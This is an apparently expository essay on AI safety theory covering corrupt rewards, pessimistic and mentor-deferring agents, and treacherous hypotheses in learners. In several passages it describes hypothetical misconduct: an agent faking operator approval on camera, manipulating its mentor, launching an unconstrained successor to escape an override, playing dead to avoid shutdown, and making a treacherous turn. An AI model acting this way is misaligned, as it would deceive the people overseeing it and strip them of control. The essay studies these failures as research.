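Extra assumptions can help even without a second source. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the true reward changes gradually between similar states, while corrupt rewards stand out from their neighbours. In the paper's small grid worlds, corrupt squares showed a reward of 11 where the true reward was 6. An ordinary learning agent went straight to a corrupt square and averaged a true reward of 48. An agent that detected and corrected such spikes reached 64, the same as an agent that could see the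 true rewards, though it took about twice as long to learn. In the depot, this method might detect the jump from 0.25 to 1 when someone bridges the contacts but miss a rise from 0.25 to 0.4 through double scanning.

Another approach, which Everitt and colleagues call quantilization, is to choose at random among all the states with a high observed reward. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, the average regret is at most about 0.06. But the agent first has to visit every state, which would be disastrous in an environment with traps.

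### Uncertainty without caution

Even an agent with suitable hypotheses about its reward can act exactly as if it had no doubts. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to find its way to a target. She expects dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward that makes the robot hurry and keep off the grass, but she forgets about lava. The reward function assigns lava an arbitrary value, so the robot may drive into it when it encounters some.

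Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat Alice's reward function as evidence of what she wants. Every reward function that would have led to the same behaviour in her training environment is about equally likely to be the one she intended. That environment contained no lava, so the reward function she wrote is no evidence of whether lava is good or bad, and the robot should be very unsure about it.

Suppose the robot thinks lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, and a shortcut across one square of lava saves three steps that cost 0.1 each. The average value of lava is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward takes the shortcut to save 0.3. It would do the same if it were certain that lava is worth 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is true in general: planning for the expected reward is the same as planning with the average reward function. (This assumes that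 the robot will not learn any more about the reward. If it could ask Alice, its uncertainty would give it a reason to do so.)

"Inverse Reward Design" therefore makes the robot plan for the worst reward function in a sample from its posterior. In the example, the robot assumes that lava is worth −10 and goes around it. Cohen and Hutter's agent also plans for the worst case, which is what separates it from the ordinary Bayesian agent at the keyboard.

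When the reward function is in doubt, worst-case planning needs a reference point. Suppose one candidate gives 0 for the road and 1 for lava, and another gives 10 for the road and 2 for lava. The worst case is 0 for the road and 1 for lava, so the robot chooses lava, which is 1 better than the road under the first candidate but 8 worse under the second. If the designers shift each candidate so that the road scores 0, lava scores +1 or −8, and the robot stays on the road. In tests by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best reference point was the average of what the robot would have encountered in training. The keyboard example avoids this problem because K and S both predict the same reward signal on the same scale.

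In simple grid worlds where the robot could identify each type of terrain directly, it reliably avoided lava that its designer had not considered. The method also worked when the robot had only raw sensor readings, with no label marking lava as a separate type. The method did worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets. The robot then had to infer what the designer wanted from behaviour planned using the classifier's labels, which no weighted sum of the raw sensor readings reproduces exactly.

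Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge two limits that pessimistic agents share. A robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The robot's prior must also give weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Their robot considers only rewards that are weighted sums of its input features, so if those features were the red, green and blue values of each square, probably none of the rewards it considers would represent what Alice wants.

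Later work applies pessimism about rewards to language models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives averaging and worst-case planning as two extremes of one formula. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves, in a simplified model, that pessimism reduces reward hacking.

### Learning the reward from the mentor

Shah's objection that the agent cannot learn a new reward does not apply to Kosoy's earlier design, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which only the mentor sees the reward. Each of the agent's hypotheses combines an environment with a reward function, and the agent judges these hypotheses partly by the mentor's actions.

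This works only if the mentor's behaviour is informative. Kosoy assumes that the mentor is less likely to take an action the more value it would lose in the long run. If an action would lose a share *x* of the best attainable value, the mentor takes it at most e^(−ρ*x*) times as often as the best action. Here ρ measures how rational the mentor is, and it must grow faster than T^(2/3) for a horizon of T steps.

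Kosoy gives an example with three actions. One leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever, another wastes a step, and the third earns 1 point. Suppose T is a million and ρ is 100,000. Entering the trap loses almost all the reward, so the mentor almost never does it, with a probability of roughly e^(−100,000). Wasting a step loses only a millionth of the total, so the mentor does this 47.5% of the time and earns a point 52.5% of the time.

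The agent can learn a lot from this mediocre mentor. In 10,000 deferrals, which make up 1% of its steps, it sees the mentor take the earning action about 500 more times than the wasteful one, too large a difference to be chance. It then takes the earning action at every step and collects almost twice as much reward as the mentor would, without ever having seen a reward.

Kosoy proves that such an agent can get its regret as close to zero as desired if the horizon is long enough. The proof assumes that the true hypothesis is on the agent's list and that the mentor is rational enough under every hypothesis. The environment can have infinitely many states. A commenter objected that a mentor who takes every action with some positive probability will eventually enter a trap. Kosoy answered that the mentor becomes more careful as the horizon grows, so the total chance of entering a trap shrinks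 to zero.

If the mentor is also uncertain about the environment, the agent does about as well as anyone could with the mentor's beliefs, provided those beliefs are well calibrated under the agent's prior. This matters because the designers usually know things about the world that a simple prior does not contain.

A mentor can become corrupt in this setting too, for example if the agent manipulates the person or sabotages the connection. In the original version, the mentor had to avoid corruption as if the agent would do the worst possible thing afterwards, a requirement Kosoy called much too strong. *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* (2017) relaxes it. A corrupt mentor can behave arbitrarily, as long as corrupting the mentor requires an action the mentor would never take. If corruption distorts the mentor's judgement only by a limited amount, the mentor's prior reluctance to take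 the corrupting action only has to outweigh the errors that would follow.

This assumption is essential. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that infers the reward from a human's actions but misreads those actions in one of two states. It concludes that the human prefers this state and stays there forever, which is the worst possible outcome. The human cannot influence whether the agent enters that state, so the human's behaviour in the safe state doesn't warn the agent about it. In Kosoy's design, the mentor's refusal to enter a corrupt state provides that warning.

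### Where the redescription fails

Shah's objection holds if the designers hard-code the reward and every hypothesis includes it. Suppose the chemical-plant agent's reward is a fixed function of the number of alarms, and a destroyed plant sets off none under any of its hypotheses. Pressing the button then has a value of 1 under every hypothesis, so worst-case planning allows it too. The agent does not know what its designers want, but nothing in its calculations represents this ignorance, so neither pessimism nor a deferral rule can take it into account.

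Theorem 11 can still protect the plant in this case, even if the agent doesn't doubt its reward function. The agent only has to keep a hypothesis in which the alarms ring forever once someone presses the button.

The redescription can also fail when the agent is uncertain about its reward but every serious candidate is wrong in a similar way. Suppose the agent at the keyboard has, instead of model S, a model F under which the reward is how happy the operators look on camera. K has a weight of 0.9, F has 0.1, and β is 0.95, so the agent keeps both. Seizing the keyboard alone is worth 1 under K but 0.05 under F. Seizing it and also putting a picture of smiling operators in front of the camera is worth 1 under both models, so the worst case for this plan is 1, and the agent prefers it to honest work.

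Adding S helps only if S has enough weight. With weights of 0.85 for K, 0.08 for F and 0.07 for S, the agent has to keep all three. The combined plan then has a worst case of 0.05, and the agent works honestly. With weights of 0.88, 0.08 and 0.04, K and F total 0.96 without S, so the agent can drop S and carries out the plan.

The agent avoids a harmful plan if some hypothesis it keeps gives the plan a low value, so S does not have to describe the designers' wishes exactly. Alice's robot avoids lava if it considers −10 a possible value, even if the right value is −1,000. The agent needs a close approximation of the true reward to do well by it, but it can avoid harm with less accurate hypotheses.

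The agent's hypotheses may not include even a rough approximation of the true environment. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's later overview of her research programme, says that a realistic agent can generally consider only hypotheses that are feasible to simulate, so designers can't assume that the true environment is among them. It adds that the theory of reinforcement learning without this assumption is much less developed. Kosoy's reply to Shah would suggest that this is a problem for capability as well as safety. But a model can be accurate enough to run a depot or a chemical plant and still give a high value to a picture of smiling operators.

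## How much rests on the mentor, and how far can the agent surpass it?

If all of an agent's hypotheses about its reward are wrong in the same way, the mentor is the only part of the design that still reflects what people want. This is the case for the agent that would seize the keyboard and hold up a picture of smiling operators. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy gave the mentor two jobs, to teach the agent its reward and to make exploration safe, and called the assumption about the mentor "quite strong". In the pessimistic designs too, human values enter through the mentor's conduct, which determines which events have a precedent.

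### Acting safely and recognizing danger

The theorems rely only on the mentor's ability to act safely, which is usually easier than recognizing that someone else's plan is dangerous.

Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the sequence is so complex that people would trust the mentor never to stumble into it. Suppose a control panel has 20 buttons, and one series of 12 presses wrecks the plant. An operator who pressed buttons at random, once a second for 30 years, would have about a 1 in 4 million chance of entering that series. But an agent that searches for profitable series might find it, and an operator who reviewed the agent's proposal might see nothing wrong. Ebtekar and Cohen contrast their Golden Handcuffs agent, whose mentor only has to know a safe action, with an earlier method that depends on such reviews,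 Human Intervention RL. In that method, a human overseer blocks catastrophic actions until a program trained on the overseer's decisions can take over.

However, the complexity that protects the operator also means that L must be large to rule out the danger. The series takes about 52 bits to describe, so L has to be about 2⁵², or 4.5 quadrillion, ignoring the unknown constant. A much smaller L is enough if the harm also has a simple sign, such as a pressure reading that passes a round number before anything breaks.

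Cohen defended the distinction between the two skills in the comments on an online essay, *Against EA community received wisdom on practical sociological questions*. (EA is effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good.) The essay criticizes AI safety researchers for largely ignoring the 2020 theorems. Cohen summarizes the theorems as proving that an agent with a high enough setting of one parameter will not aim to kill everyone, while still achieving at least human-level intelligence. Rubi Hudson, another commenter, objected that this summary left out strong assumptions, including a human with access to the ground truth about the universe. Cohen answered that the paper makes no such assumption, and that the mentor could be a two-year-old or a corpse. Hudson maintained that the system is only as safe as the mentor, and so is safe only if the mentor knows what is safe.

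Cohen replied that, by Corollary 14, the agent will not aim to kill everyone, regardless of what the mentor would do. Cohen also said that for Theorem 11 to be interesting, the mentor "just needs to act safely" and doesn't have to know what is safe.

Cohen is right about the mathematics, since the proof of Theorem 11 works for any mentor. Corollary 14 also removes one reason to worry about manipulation. In the imaginary environment, reward stops after the event no matter who caused it, so the agent has nothing to gain from tricking its mentor into causing it. But Hudson is right that the agent and mentor together are no safer than the mentor alone. And although the safety theorem would hold even if the mentor were a corpse, Corollary 6 would then promise only that the agent performs at least as well as a corpse. To get both halves of Cohen's summary, the designers need a competent and careful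 mentor.

### Where a safe mentor would come from

In 2018 a commenter asked Kosoy why anyone should assume such a mentor exists. The commenter argued that, to avoid catastrophic actions and sometimes take the best one, a mentor would need good judgment about much of the AI's own decision-making, including its models of the world.

Kosoy agreed that the problem was real and restated it as the risk that a mentor who acts sanely when working alone may not do so when sharing control with an AI. What people do next depends on what they remember, such as what they have checked and what they were about to do. Suppose the plant agent has closed three of five valves, exactly as the mentor would have done. A mentor who takes over then sees the closed valves but does not know why they were closed, and so may not be able to carry on safely. The commenter added that an AI can change the world in ways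 the mentor does not understand. It might be halfway through building a nuclear reactor when a mentor who knows nothing about reactors has to take over.

Ebtekar and Cohen's guarantee depends on mentors never causing the bad event. They list as an open problem how feasible this is when each mentor inherits the past actions of other policies. Their algorithm may add to the difficulty. When the agent's expected value falls to −1, a mentor gets control for a single step, and if the value then rises above −1, the agent resumes. A mentor who opens a relief valve, intending to close it a step later, may no longer be in control by then. With several mentors, the algorithm can pick any of them each time, so one may undo what another has started. Designers could let a mentor keep control for longer, but the mentor would still start from a situation that the agent had created.

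Extra mentors also add risk. The agent may cause an event as soon as enough precedents exist, and any mentor can supply them, so the agent's safety depends on its most careless mentor, even though the performance theorem compares it with the best one. If each of ten mentors independently has a 0.1% chance of ever causing a particular catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is about 1%.

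A person with a good record may still be an unsafe mentor. Kosoy suggested in 2018, as a speculative hypothesis, that humanity has avoided traps mainly because its environment is fairly forgiving. A small group can hardly lead all of humanity into a trap, and large groups rarely agree to try something unusual. A commenter objected that people also avoid traps by thinking ahead, citing nuclear deterrence and the ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Kosoy replied that, as far as she knew, people acted on CFCs only after some of the damage was already apparent. If Kosoy's hypothesis is even partly right, some of an ordinary person's safety comes from a lack of power, and an agent removes that protection when it gives the person control of something powerful.

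### The nanorobot and the diary

In the 2019 exchange with Kosoy, Rohin Shah described an AI that has learned to maximize paperclips. It builds a complicated gadget, and the mentor does not realize it is a self-replicating nanorobot that will turn atoms into paperclips. Shah did not think delegative reinforcement learning would help here.

Kosoy answered that a mentor would not do something strange and complicated without understanding it, so the AI could not do it either. This answer does not require the mentor to see that the gadget is dangerous, because Kosoy's rule depends on whether the mentor would build it, and a sensible person does not build machines they don't understand.

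But the rule applies to single actions. An online introduction to Kosoy's work, *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, explains that the agent and the mentor must share one set of actions, such as pressing keys on the same keyboard. In a correction there, Kosoy wrote that the agent takes only actions it is fairly confident the mentor could take in the current situation. Suppose the gadget takes 1,000 keystrokes, and at each point the mentor might well press the next key. Every keystroke then passes the check, even though the mentor would never have made the whole gadget. Kosoy's theorem excludes this by assuming that the mentor is sane in every state, which has to include keystroke 900, when the mentor faces a nearly finished machine they don't understand.

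The Golden Handcuffs agent offers less help here. Ebtekar and Cohen show that their agent never takes an action that all its mentors would avoid, but only if short programs can describe the mentors. If a program that imitated a human mentor took up a megabyte, L would have to be about 2 to the power of 8 million. With human mentors, the agent therefore usefully protects only against simple events, and a strange gadget may not cause such an event until it is too late.

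Kosoy's remedy is for the mentor to keep a diary, writing down their thoughts as a normal part of the work and acting on a complicated plan only after setting out the reasons for it. An agent that may do only what the mentor might do has to keep the diary too. Before it builds a reactor, it must explain the reactor in terms that the mentor could understand and find convincing. The diary also helps with handovers, since a mentor who takes over can read why three valves are closed. The 2018 commenter thought this amounted to ordinary transparency. Kosoy replied that transparency would follow from the rule limiting the agent to what the mentor might do, together with the mild assumption that a diary exists, so designers would not have to add it separately.

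The diary gives some protection against manipulation, because the agent can use only explanations that the mentor might have written. Kosoy considered this insufficient, because the agent could write down every argument the mentor could think of for a plan and leave out those against it. To strengthen the method, Kosoy proposed building on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge.

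Later experiments with language models support the concern about one-sided arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared models trained to debate an opponent with models trained to persuade a judge unopposed. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but further training of the unopposed persuaders brought no such improvement. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind's alignment team, describes a similar method in which one model proposes a solution to a mathematics problem, another criticizes it, and a third decides whether it is correct. That decision serves as the reward. These results are encouraging, but a gain of 4 points is small when one wrong decision could be irreversible. Mathematics problems also have definite answers, which a question about an unfamiliar machine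 may not.

Debate also brings back the harder demand that the mentor judge someone else's plan, such as by deciding whether to believe an explanation of a reactor. Shah asked whether the method offered any safety that a human could not provide by reviewing all the AI's actions. Kosoy said that the current version was more or less a way to make such a review more efficient, but that the review should be rather conservative. A conservative reviewer refuses whatever they do not understand, so an agent that hid a plan's danger would still have to make the mentor wrongly believe they understood the plan.

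### Agents that build other agents

The mentor's override can stop only an agent built with it. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent might create a successor without the Golden Handcuffs, and that the mentor may be unable to stop it.

Suppose the plant agent writes a control program and starts it on another computer. The new program expects no penalty of −L and never hands control to anyone. If mentors start programs every day, the event "someone has just started a program" has thousands of precedents, so the safety theorem does not prevent the launch. The launch is dangerous because of what the program will do later, and an event defined by that later behaviour can be as hard to recognize as the approaching brake failure in the parcel depot. When the program causes a catastrophe, the original agent's expected value drops and a mentor takes over, but the new program keeps running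 even if the mentor shuts down the original agent.

Even an agent that doesn't want to escape the override might build a successor for a more ordinary reason, such as to help it produce more. The agent usually plans as if it would never yield to a mentor, so it sees no benefit in removing the override. Ebtekar and Cohen compare this with an older proposal for an agent that people can switch off, which plans as if nobody will ever press the off button. That older agent would not spend resources to protect the button. But if it learned that its operator would scrap it for ignoring the button, it might play dead when someone pressed the button. That would leave it open to losing reward, so it might try to persuade people or gain power to protect itself. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their own design to be more robust because the agent's own doubts trigger the override.

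The penalty discourages some successors. In the hypotheses with a reward of −L, the penalty follows the event no matter who causes it, so an agent that expects its program to soon cause a simple, unprecedented event has a reason not to launch that program. Discounting weakens this reason. At γ = 0.99, a loss 1,000 steps away counts for about 1/23,000 of an immediate one. If the agent's expected value after the event is −1, an event that far away lowers the value of launching the program by less than 0.0001, which a small increase in output would outweigh. A larger L helps, but no fixed L is large enough for every delay. Ebtekar and Cohen list mechanisms that prevent unsafe successors as future work.

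### What the caution costs

The Golden Handcuffs agent may have to defer very often before it becomes confident. The bound on deferrals caused by low expected value was L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w(μ)). With L = 2²⁰, γ = 0.99 and ln(1/w(μ)) = 100, that is

1,048,576 × 100 × 100 ≈ 10.5 billion.

At one step per second, this many deferrals would take more than 330 years. At a thousand steps per second, they would take about four months, but no human could choose actions that fast, so the mentor would have to be another program. Ebtekar and Cohen allow trusted AI policies as mentors.

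The number is an upper limit, not a forecast. The agent defers in this way only if it gives the penalty a discounted probability of at least 1/L, here about one in a million. Each time the penalty fails to arrive, the world-models that predicted it lose weight, and ln(1/w(μ)) limits the agent's total suspicion. The bound describes an agent that spreads this suspicion as thinly as possible, with just enough at each step to bring in a mentor. A real run might use up most of it in a few large doubts and involve far fewer deferrals. But ln(1/w(μ)) = 100 corresponds to a true environment that takes only about 144 bits to describe, and a chemical plant would take many more, which would raise the limit.

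The mentors' workload from random rollouts is more predictable because the rollouts follow a fixed schedule. With γ = 0.99, each step around the millionth has a 1% chance of starting a rollout, which lasts about 230 steps. So the agent acts on its own for about 100 steps between rollouts, and mentors choose about 70% of the actions. Their share does not fall to 10% until about the 50-billionth step. Designers could explore less, but the performance theorem as stated assumes this schedule.

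Cohen has conceded that the 2020 agent might need an enormously long training period. He regards this, like the agent's intractability, as a problem for computer science rather than philosophy. That may be so, but the length of training partly depends on how much caution the designers ask for. Cohen and Hutter mention experiments from 2003 in which Gaskett found that planning for the worst outcome did more harm than good. Their agent is less extreme because it ignores the least likely world-models, but a β close to 1 makes it consider most of them.

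More time does not remove the ban on beneficial novelty. Ebtekar and Cohen note that if an event requires superhuman performance that no mentor can achieve, their agent will not cause the event either. Suppose the plant's highest daily output under the mentors was 950 tonnes. "Today's output has just passed 1,024 tonnes" is a simple, unprecedented event, so an agent with a large enough L will not be the first to cause it, even if the extra output would be safe. The agent might bring output close to 1,024 tonnes and leave a mentor to pass it, which would create the precedent. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that more powerful or adventurous mentors might help, if formal verification can show that they are safe.

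### Doing better than the mentor

Even so, an agent can do much better than its mentor without causing any new kind of event. Kosoy's agent nearly doubled the reward of a mediocre mentor by always doing what the mentor did about half the time. Cohen and Hutter argue that a pessimistic agent could also gain by noticing patterns that people miss. They have not proved this, because the only stronger performance guarantee they know of for such general environments is asymptotic optimality, which rules out safe behaviour.

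Their informal argument is that an agent with no pessimism should do far better than a human at most tasks, so unless performance drops suddenly as pessimism increases, a more pessimistic agent should still do modestly better than a human. As a rough guide, an agent with β = 0.99 acts on any pattern that a reasonable observer of the same data would be more than 99% sure of. So they ask how often people fail to notice and exploit such patterns, and hesitantly answer "very often".

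The safety theorem needs a β much closer to 1 than 0.99. For a 20-bit event, β had to be within about 5 billionths of 1, so by the same guide the agent would have to be that sure of a pattern before using it. Meeting this stricter standard need not take much more data. Suppose the agent starts out thinking that a pattern is as likely to be real as not, and each new observation doubles the odds in favour. It passes 99% certainty after 7 observations and the stricter standard after 28. Even the standard for a 100-bit event, within about 4 × 10⁻³³ of 1, takes 108 observations. A plant that records its temperatures every minute can collect that much evidence about a slowly clogging pipe in an afternoon. However, the agent could not learn what an untried catalyst does from any amount of routine data.

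An agent can also surpass its mentor by copying the mentor's best work. Kosoy told Shah that a later version of the theory should limit how far the agent's policy may depart from the mentor's, so that the agent does everything the mentor would do on their "best day". One way to do this is quantilization, which here means sampling from the courses of action the mentor might take and keeping only the best fraction.

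If the agent picks at random from the best 1% of the mentor's possible courses of action, any harm is at most 100 times as likely as with the mentor, so a one-in-a-million risk becomes at most one in 10,000. If the mentor's results follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the best 1% average about 127. Picking from the best millionth instead raises the average to about 150, but the one-in-a-million risk could then become a certainty.

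Commenters on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* thought this method could be modestly superhuman, and perhaps much faster than humans. One warned that designers could easily push it too far by applying the selection at every step instead of once to a long-term policy. An agent that picks from the better half of the mentor's options at each of 20 steps can make a harmful sequence about a million times as likely. It would then behave like an ordinary optimizer that chooses human-looking actions.

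An agent kept this close to its mentor differs somewhat from the one that worries the critics. Shah worried about a system that works against people on purpose, which is most dangerous when it can find plans that nobody has thought of. The theorems restrict that ability. They still allow an agent to be faster, more consistent and more observant than any person, which could be very valuable. One commenter argued that even AI systems with merely good alignment would help researchers build better-aligned ones.

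The difficulty returns when people want something new from the agent, such as a different catalyst or a new kind of reactor. A mentor has to take the first step. If the idea came from the agent, the mentor has to not only act safely but also judge whether the agent's plan is dangerous.

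## Do the guarantees stop a treacherous hypothesis inside the learner?

A malign hypothesis misleads an agent from inside, unlike a wrong reward or a careless mentor. It predicts well until a false prediction serves its own goal. The theorems offer protection against this if the learner can ask a mentor and still gives the true hypothesis enough weight. Researchers disagree mainly about how many questions the learner would need to ask.

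### How a learner comes to trust a malign hypothesis

Suppose the chemical-plant agent starts with a weight of 0.001 on the true hypothesis, H, and 0.01 on a malign one, M. The rest is on poor predictors, which give each day's readings half the probability that H and M give them. For 1,000 days, M and H make identical predictions. The poor predictors' weight relative to H halves every day and soon becomes negligible, but the ratio of M to H stays at 10 to 1, so the agent ends up 91% sure of M. Then M predicts that pressing the button will raise output to its maximum, when in fact it will destroy the plant. If running the plant as usual is worth 0.6, and pressing the button is worth 1 under M and 0 under H, an ordinary Bayesian agent presses it, because it expects 0.91 from pressing and 0.6 from running the plant as usual.

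The agent updated its beliefs correctly. Bayesian updating compares hypotheses only by their tested predictions, and nobody had ever tested the button.

Rohin Shah gave a more exotic example in a discussion of Michael Cohen's online post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). (Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that whatever a learning process produces does not pursue a goal of its own.) In Shah's example, a hypothesis simulates an alien civilization that realizes it is in a simulation. The civilization predicts well so that updating will favour the hypothesis, and eventually carries out a treacherous turn.

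The agent presses the button out of ignorance, but M intends it to. The proofs don't need to detect that intent, because they treat M like any other false hypothesis, but the intent does affect which proofs are useful. Honest errors can fall anywhere, and most do little harm, so a low average error is reassuring if the errors are honest. M can be right a million times and wrong only about the button, so a useful guarantee has to limit the harm from a single error at the worst possible moment.

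### Asking when hypotheses disagree

Kosoy argued in her 2019 exchange with Shah that deferring to a mentor gives an agent this protection. To cause harm, M must at some point favor an action that H predicts will be harmful. The agent can notice this disagreement without knowing which hypothesis is malign, so it defers to the mentor. The mentor then does something M did not predict, and the agent drops M.

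The delegative algorithm checks this action as it checked the scanner contacts in the parcel depot. Under H, the mentor would never press the button, so the agent defers instead of pressing it. If M predicts that the mentor will certainly press, one deferral refutes M. If M gives pressing a probability of only 1%, at most 1,146 deferrals are needed to bring M's weight below 0.0001.

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent is also safe in this example. M holds only 91% of the weight, so at β = 0.95 the agent must also keep H, and the worst case for pressing the button is 0. Cohen said in 2021 that this agent's prediction method handles malign hypotheses in much the same way, but that he and Hutter had not proved finite error bounds for it. The newer result has such bounds, but for the simpler task of imitating a mentor.

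### An imitator that queries with what is left over

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that has no reward and makes no plans. It only tries to act as its mentor (the paper's "demonstrator") would. Earlier theory on imitation assumed that the environment restarts, like a driving program that gets a new car after every crash. This imitator has to learn without restarts.

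Like the pessimistic agent, the imitator keeps a posterior over mentor-models. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models and makes the imitator more cautious. The imitator takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any kept model gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator queries the mentor with the remaining probability.

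For example, take four models with weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.099 and 0.001, and let α be 0.01. The imitator drops the fourth model, because 0.001 is less than 0.01 times the total. The other three might predict the mentor's next action as follows.

| Model | Run as usual | Open the relief valve | Press the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (weight 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| B (weight 0.3) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
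| C (weight 0.099) | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Lowest of the three | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.85, so the imitator queries with probability 0.15. It will not press the button itself, because A and B both assign zero probability to the mentor pressing it. If A is the true model, the valve opens with probability 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.18, slightly less than the 0.20 if the mentor were acting alone.

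When M turns treacherous, it assigns probability 1 to the mentor pressing the button, while H assigns probability 1 to the mentor running the plant as usual. Each action's lowest probability across the hypotheses is therefore 0, so the imitator queries with probability 1, even though M has 91% of the weight. When the mentor runs the plant as usual, M's weight falls to zero.

### What the imitator's theorems promise

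All of this depends on the learner keeping the true model. By Theorem 2, the learner never drops it with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's prior weight. If w is 0.5 and α is 0.005, that probability is at least 99%.

Koen Holtman, a commenter on Cohen's post, showed what happens if α is too large. He imagined 10 billion equally likely models that have all predicted perfectly so far. With α = 10⁻⁴, the imitator keeps only 10,000 of them, so the true model has a one-in-a-million chance of being included. If the 10,000 then agree on a harmful action, the imitator takes it without querying. With α below 10⁻¹⁰, the imitator keeps all the models and would query. The designers therefore have to estimate w before they can set α, and Cohen and colleagues say they have no general advice on how to do so.

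Theorem 1 limits the queries. If θ is the probability of querying at a given step, then

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ S, where S = (A/α³) · (24/w + 12)

and A is the number of actions. The query probability therefore has to shrink towards zero, but the queries need not stop. An imitator that queried with probability 1/√t at step t would satisfy the bound and would still make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps.

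The bound is loose. For the plant, with three actions, w = 0.5 and α = 0.005, S is about 1.4 billion. S also grows quickly as w shrinks. If the designers keep α at a fixed fraction of w, halving a small w makes S about 16 times as large. As with the pessimistic agent, watching the mentor first can raise w. One observation nearly doubles the weight of the truth if half the models confidently predict the wrong action, but the weight hardly rises if the models differ from the truth at only one step each, because every observation then removes just one of them.

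The main safety result, Theorem 5, concerns events that would be unlikely if the mentor did everything. It assumes that the environment and the mentor respond to what an action is and not to who chose it. Let p be the probability that the mentor, acting alone, would bring about a certain bad event within t steps. Let P be the probability that the event happens with the imitator in charge and the true model always among the kept ones. The proof shows that

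P · e^(−(t²S/P)^(1/3)) ≤ p,

and the theorem rearranges this into a limit on P. As p shrinks to zero, P has to shrink to zero as well.

At each step, the imitator is at most 1 + θ times as likely as the mentor to take any particular action. When the imitator is confident, θ is near 0 and the chance can hardly rise, but when it is very unsure, the chance can almost double. These factors multiply across steps, so ten very uncertain steps could make an unlikely sequence up to about 1,000 times as likely.

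Theorem 5 is strongest when p is exactly 0, because P is then 0 too. The guarantee is much weaker for events that are merely rare. In the plant example, for the theorem to ensure that P is at most 1% over 1,000 steps, p would have to be below about 1 in 10 to the power of 228,000, which is far smaller than a one-in-a-billion chance that the mentor presses the button.

The imitator may do much better than its bounds suggest. Cohen and colleagues tested it on an imaginary travel agency with three clients. For each restaurant recommendation, the mentor answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and each client quits if the answers clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator considered 531,441 models of the mentor, with α = 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it made about 487 queries per run, roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client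 ever quit. Theorem 1 only bounds the sum at about 2 × 10⁵⁰. But none of the models in this test was malign, so the test gives little evidence about how many queries a treacherous hypothesis would cause.

### Christiano's case of N hypotheses

Cohen called the result a formal solution to the inner alignment problem. Shah thought it left out most of what makes the problem hard in practice but was clearly some kind of solution, because it prevents the learner from following the wrong model with some probability. Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", thought most of the danger lay in how training a neural network differs from Bayesian updating. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, asked how many queries the method would need.

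In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, he described a case with N decisions and N equally likely hypotheses about a mentor, only one of which is true. On each decision, one hypothesis predicts a different action from all the others. On N − 1 decisions, this outlier is wrong. On the remaining one, the outlier is the true hypothesis, and all the others predict the same catastrophic action. The learner cannot tell in advance which decision that is, so it has to query the mentor whenever there is an outlier. Most queries eliminate just one hypothesis, and in the worst case the learner needs about N queries.

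The number of queries therefore grows like 1/w, while the error bounds for ordinary Bayesian prediction grow only like the logarithm of 1/w. Christiano thought that w was probably below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴ for an accurate model of a human being. The logarithm of 1/w is then around 10¹⁴, while 1/w has about 30 trillion digits.

Cohen agreed that such a case needs about N queries, and said that his own bound was worse. But he thought the case "pretty preposterous" as a description of the real world. If the learner's first observation were a paragraph of text, he expected at least half of the models with more weight than the truth to have predicted some other text. As long as that continues, each observation rules out a large share of those models, and the number of queries stays logarithmic. It could become linear later, once the only serious rivals to the truth are models that could predict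 the mentor correctly but deliberately err at different times. By then, the truth's weight would depend on how it compares with the weight of those treacherous models rather than on its tiny starting value. Christiano replied that if safety relies on this, the theorem should include it.

### Kosoy's bound

Kosoy answered with an algorithm in which the number of queries depends on that comparison. Let δ be a lower limit on the prior weight of the true hypothesis, and ε an upper limit on the combined prior weight of all the malign ones. (This ε is unrelated to the one in the definition of a sane mentor.) The mentor has two possible actions, and every hypothesis definitely predicts one of them. The learner starts by discarding every hypothesis with a prior weight below δ. At each step, it adds up the weight of the hypotheses that predict each action, excluding any that have ever been wrong.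 If the totals differ by more than ε, or if all the hypotheses it counted agree, the learner takes the action with more weight. Otherwise it queries the mentor.

When one action leads by more than ε, removing all the malign hypotheses could not change which action wins, so the learner acts as it would with only its honest hypotheses. If ε = 0.1, the learner acts without asking when the split is 0.7 to 0.3. It queries the mentor when the split is 0.52 to 0.48, and the answer eliminates about half of the weight.

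After roughly log₂(1/ε) such queries, the total remaining weight is down to about ε. No lead can then exceed ε, so the learner queries at every disagreement. Each query eliminates at least one hypothesis with a weight of δ or more, and at most about ε/δ of these are left. The total is roughly

log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ.

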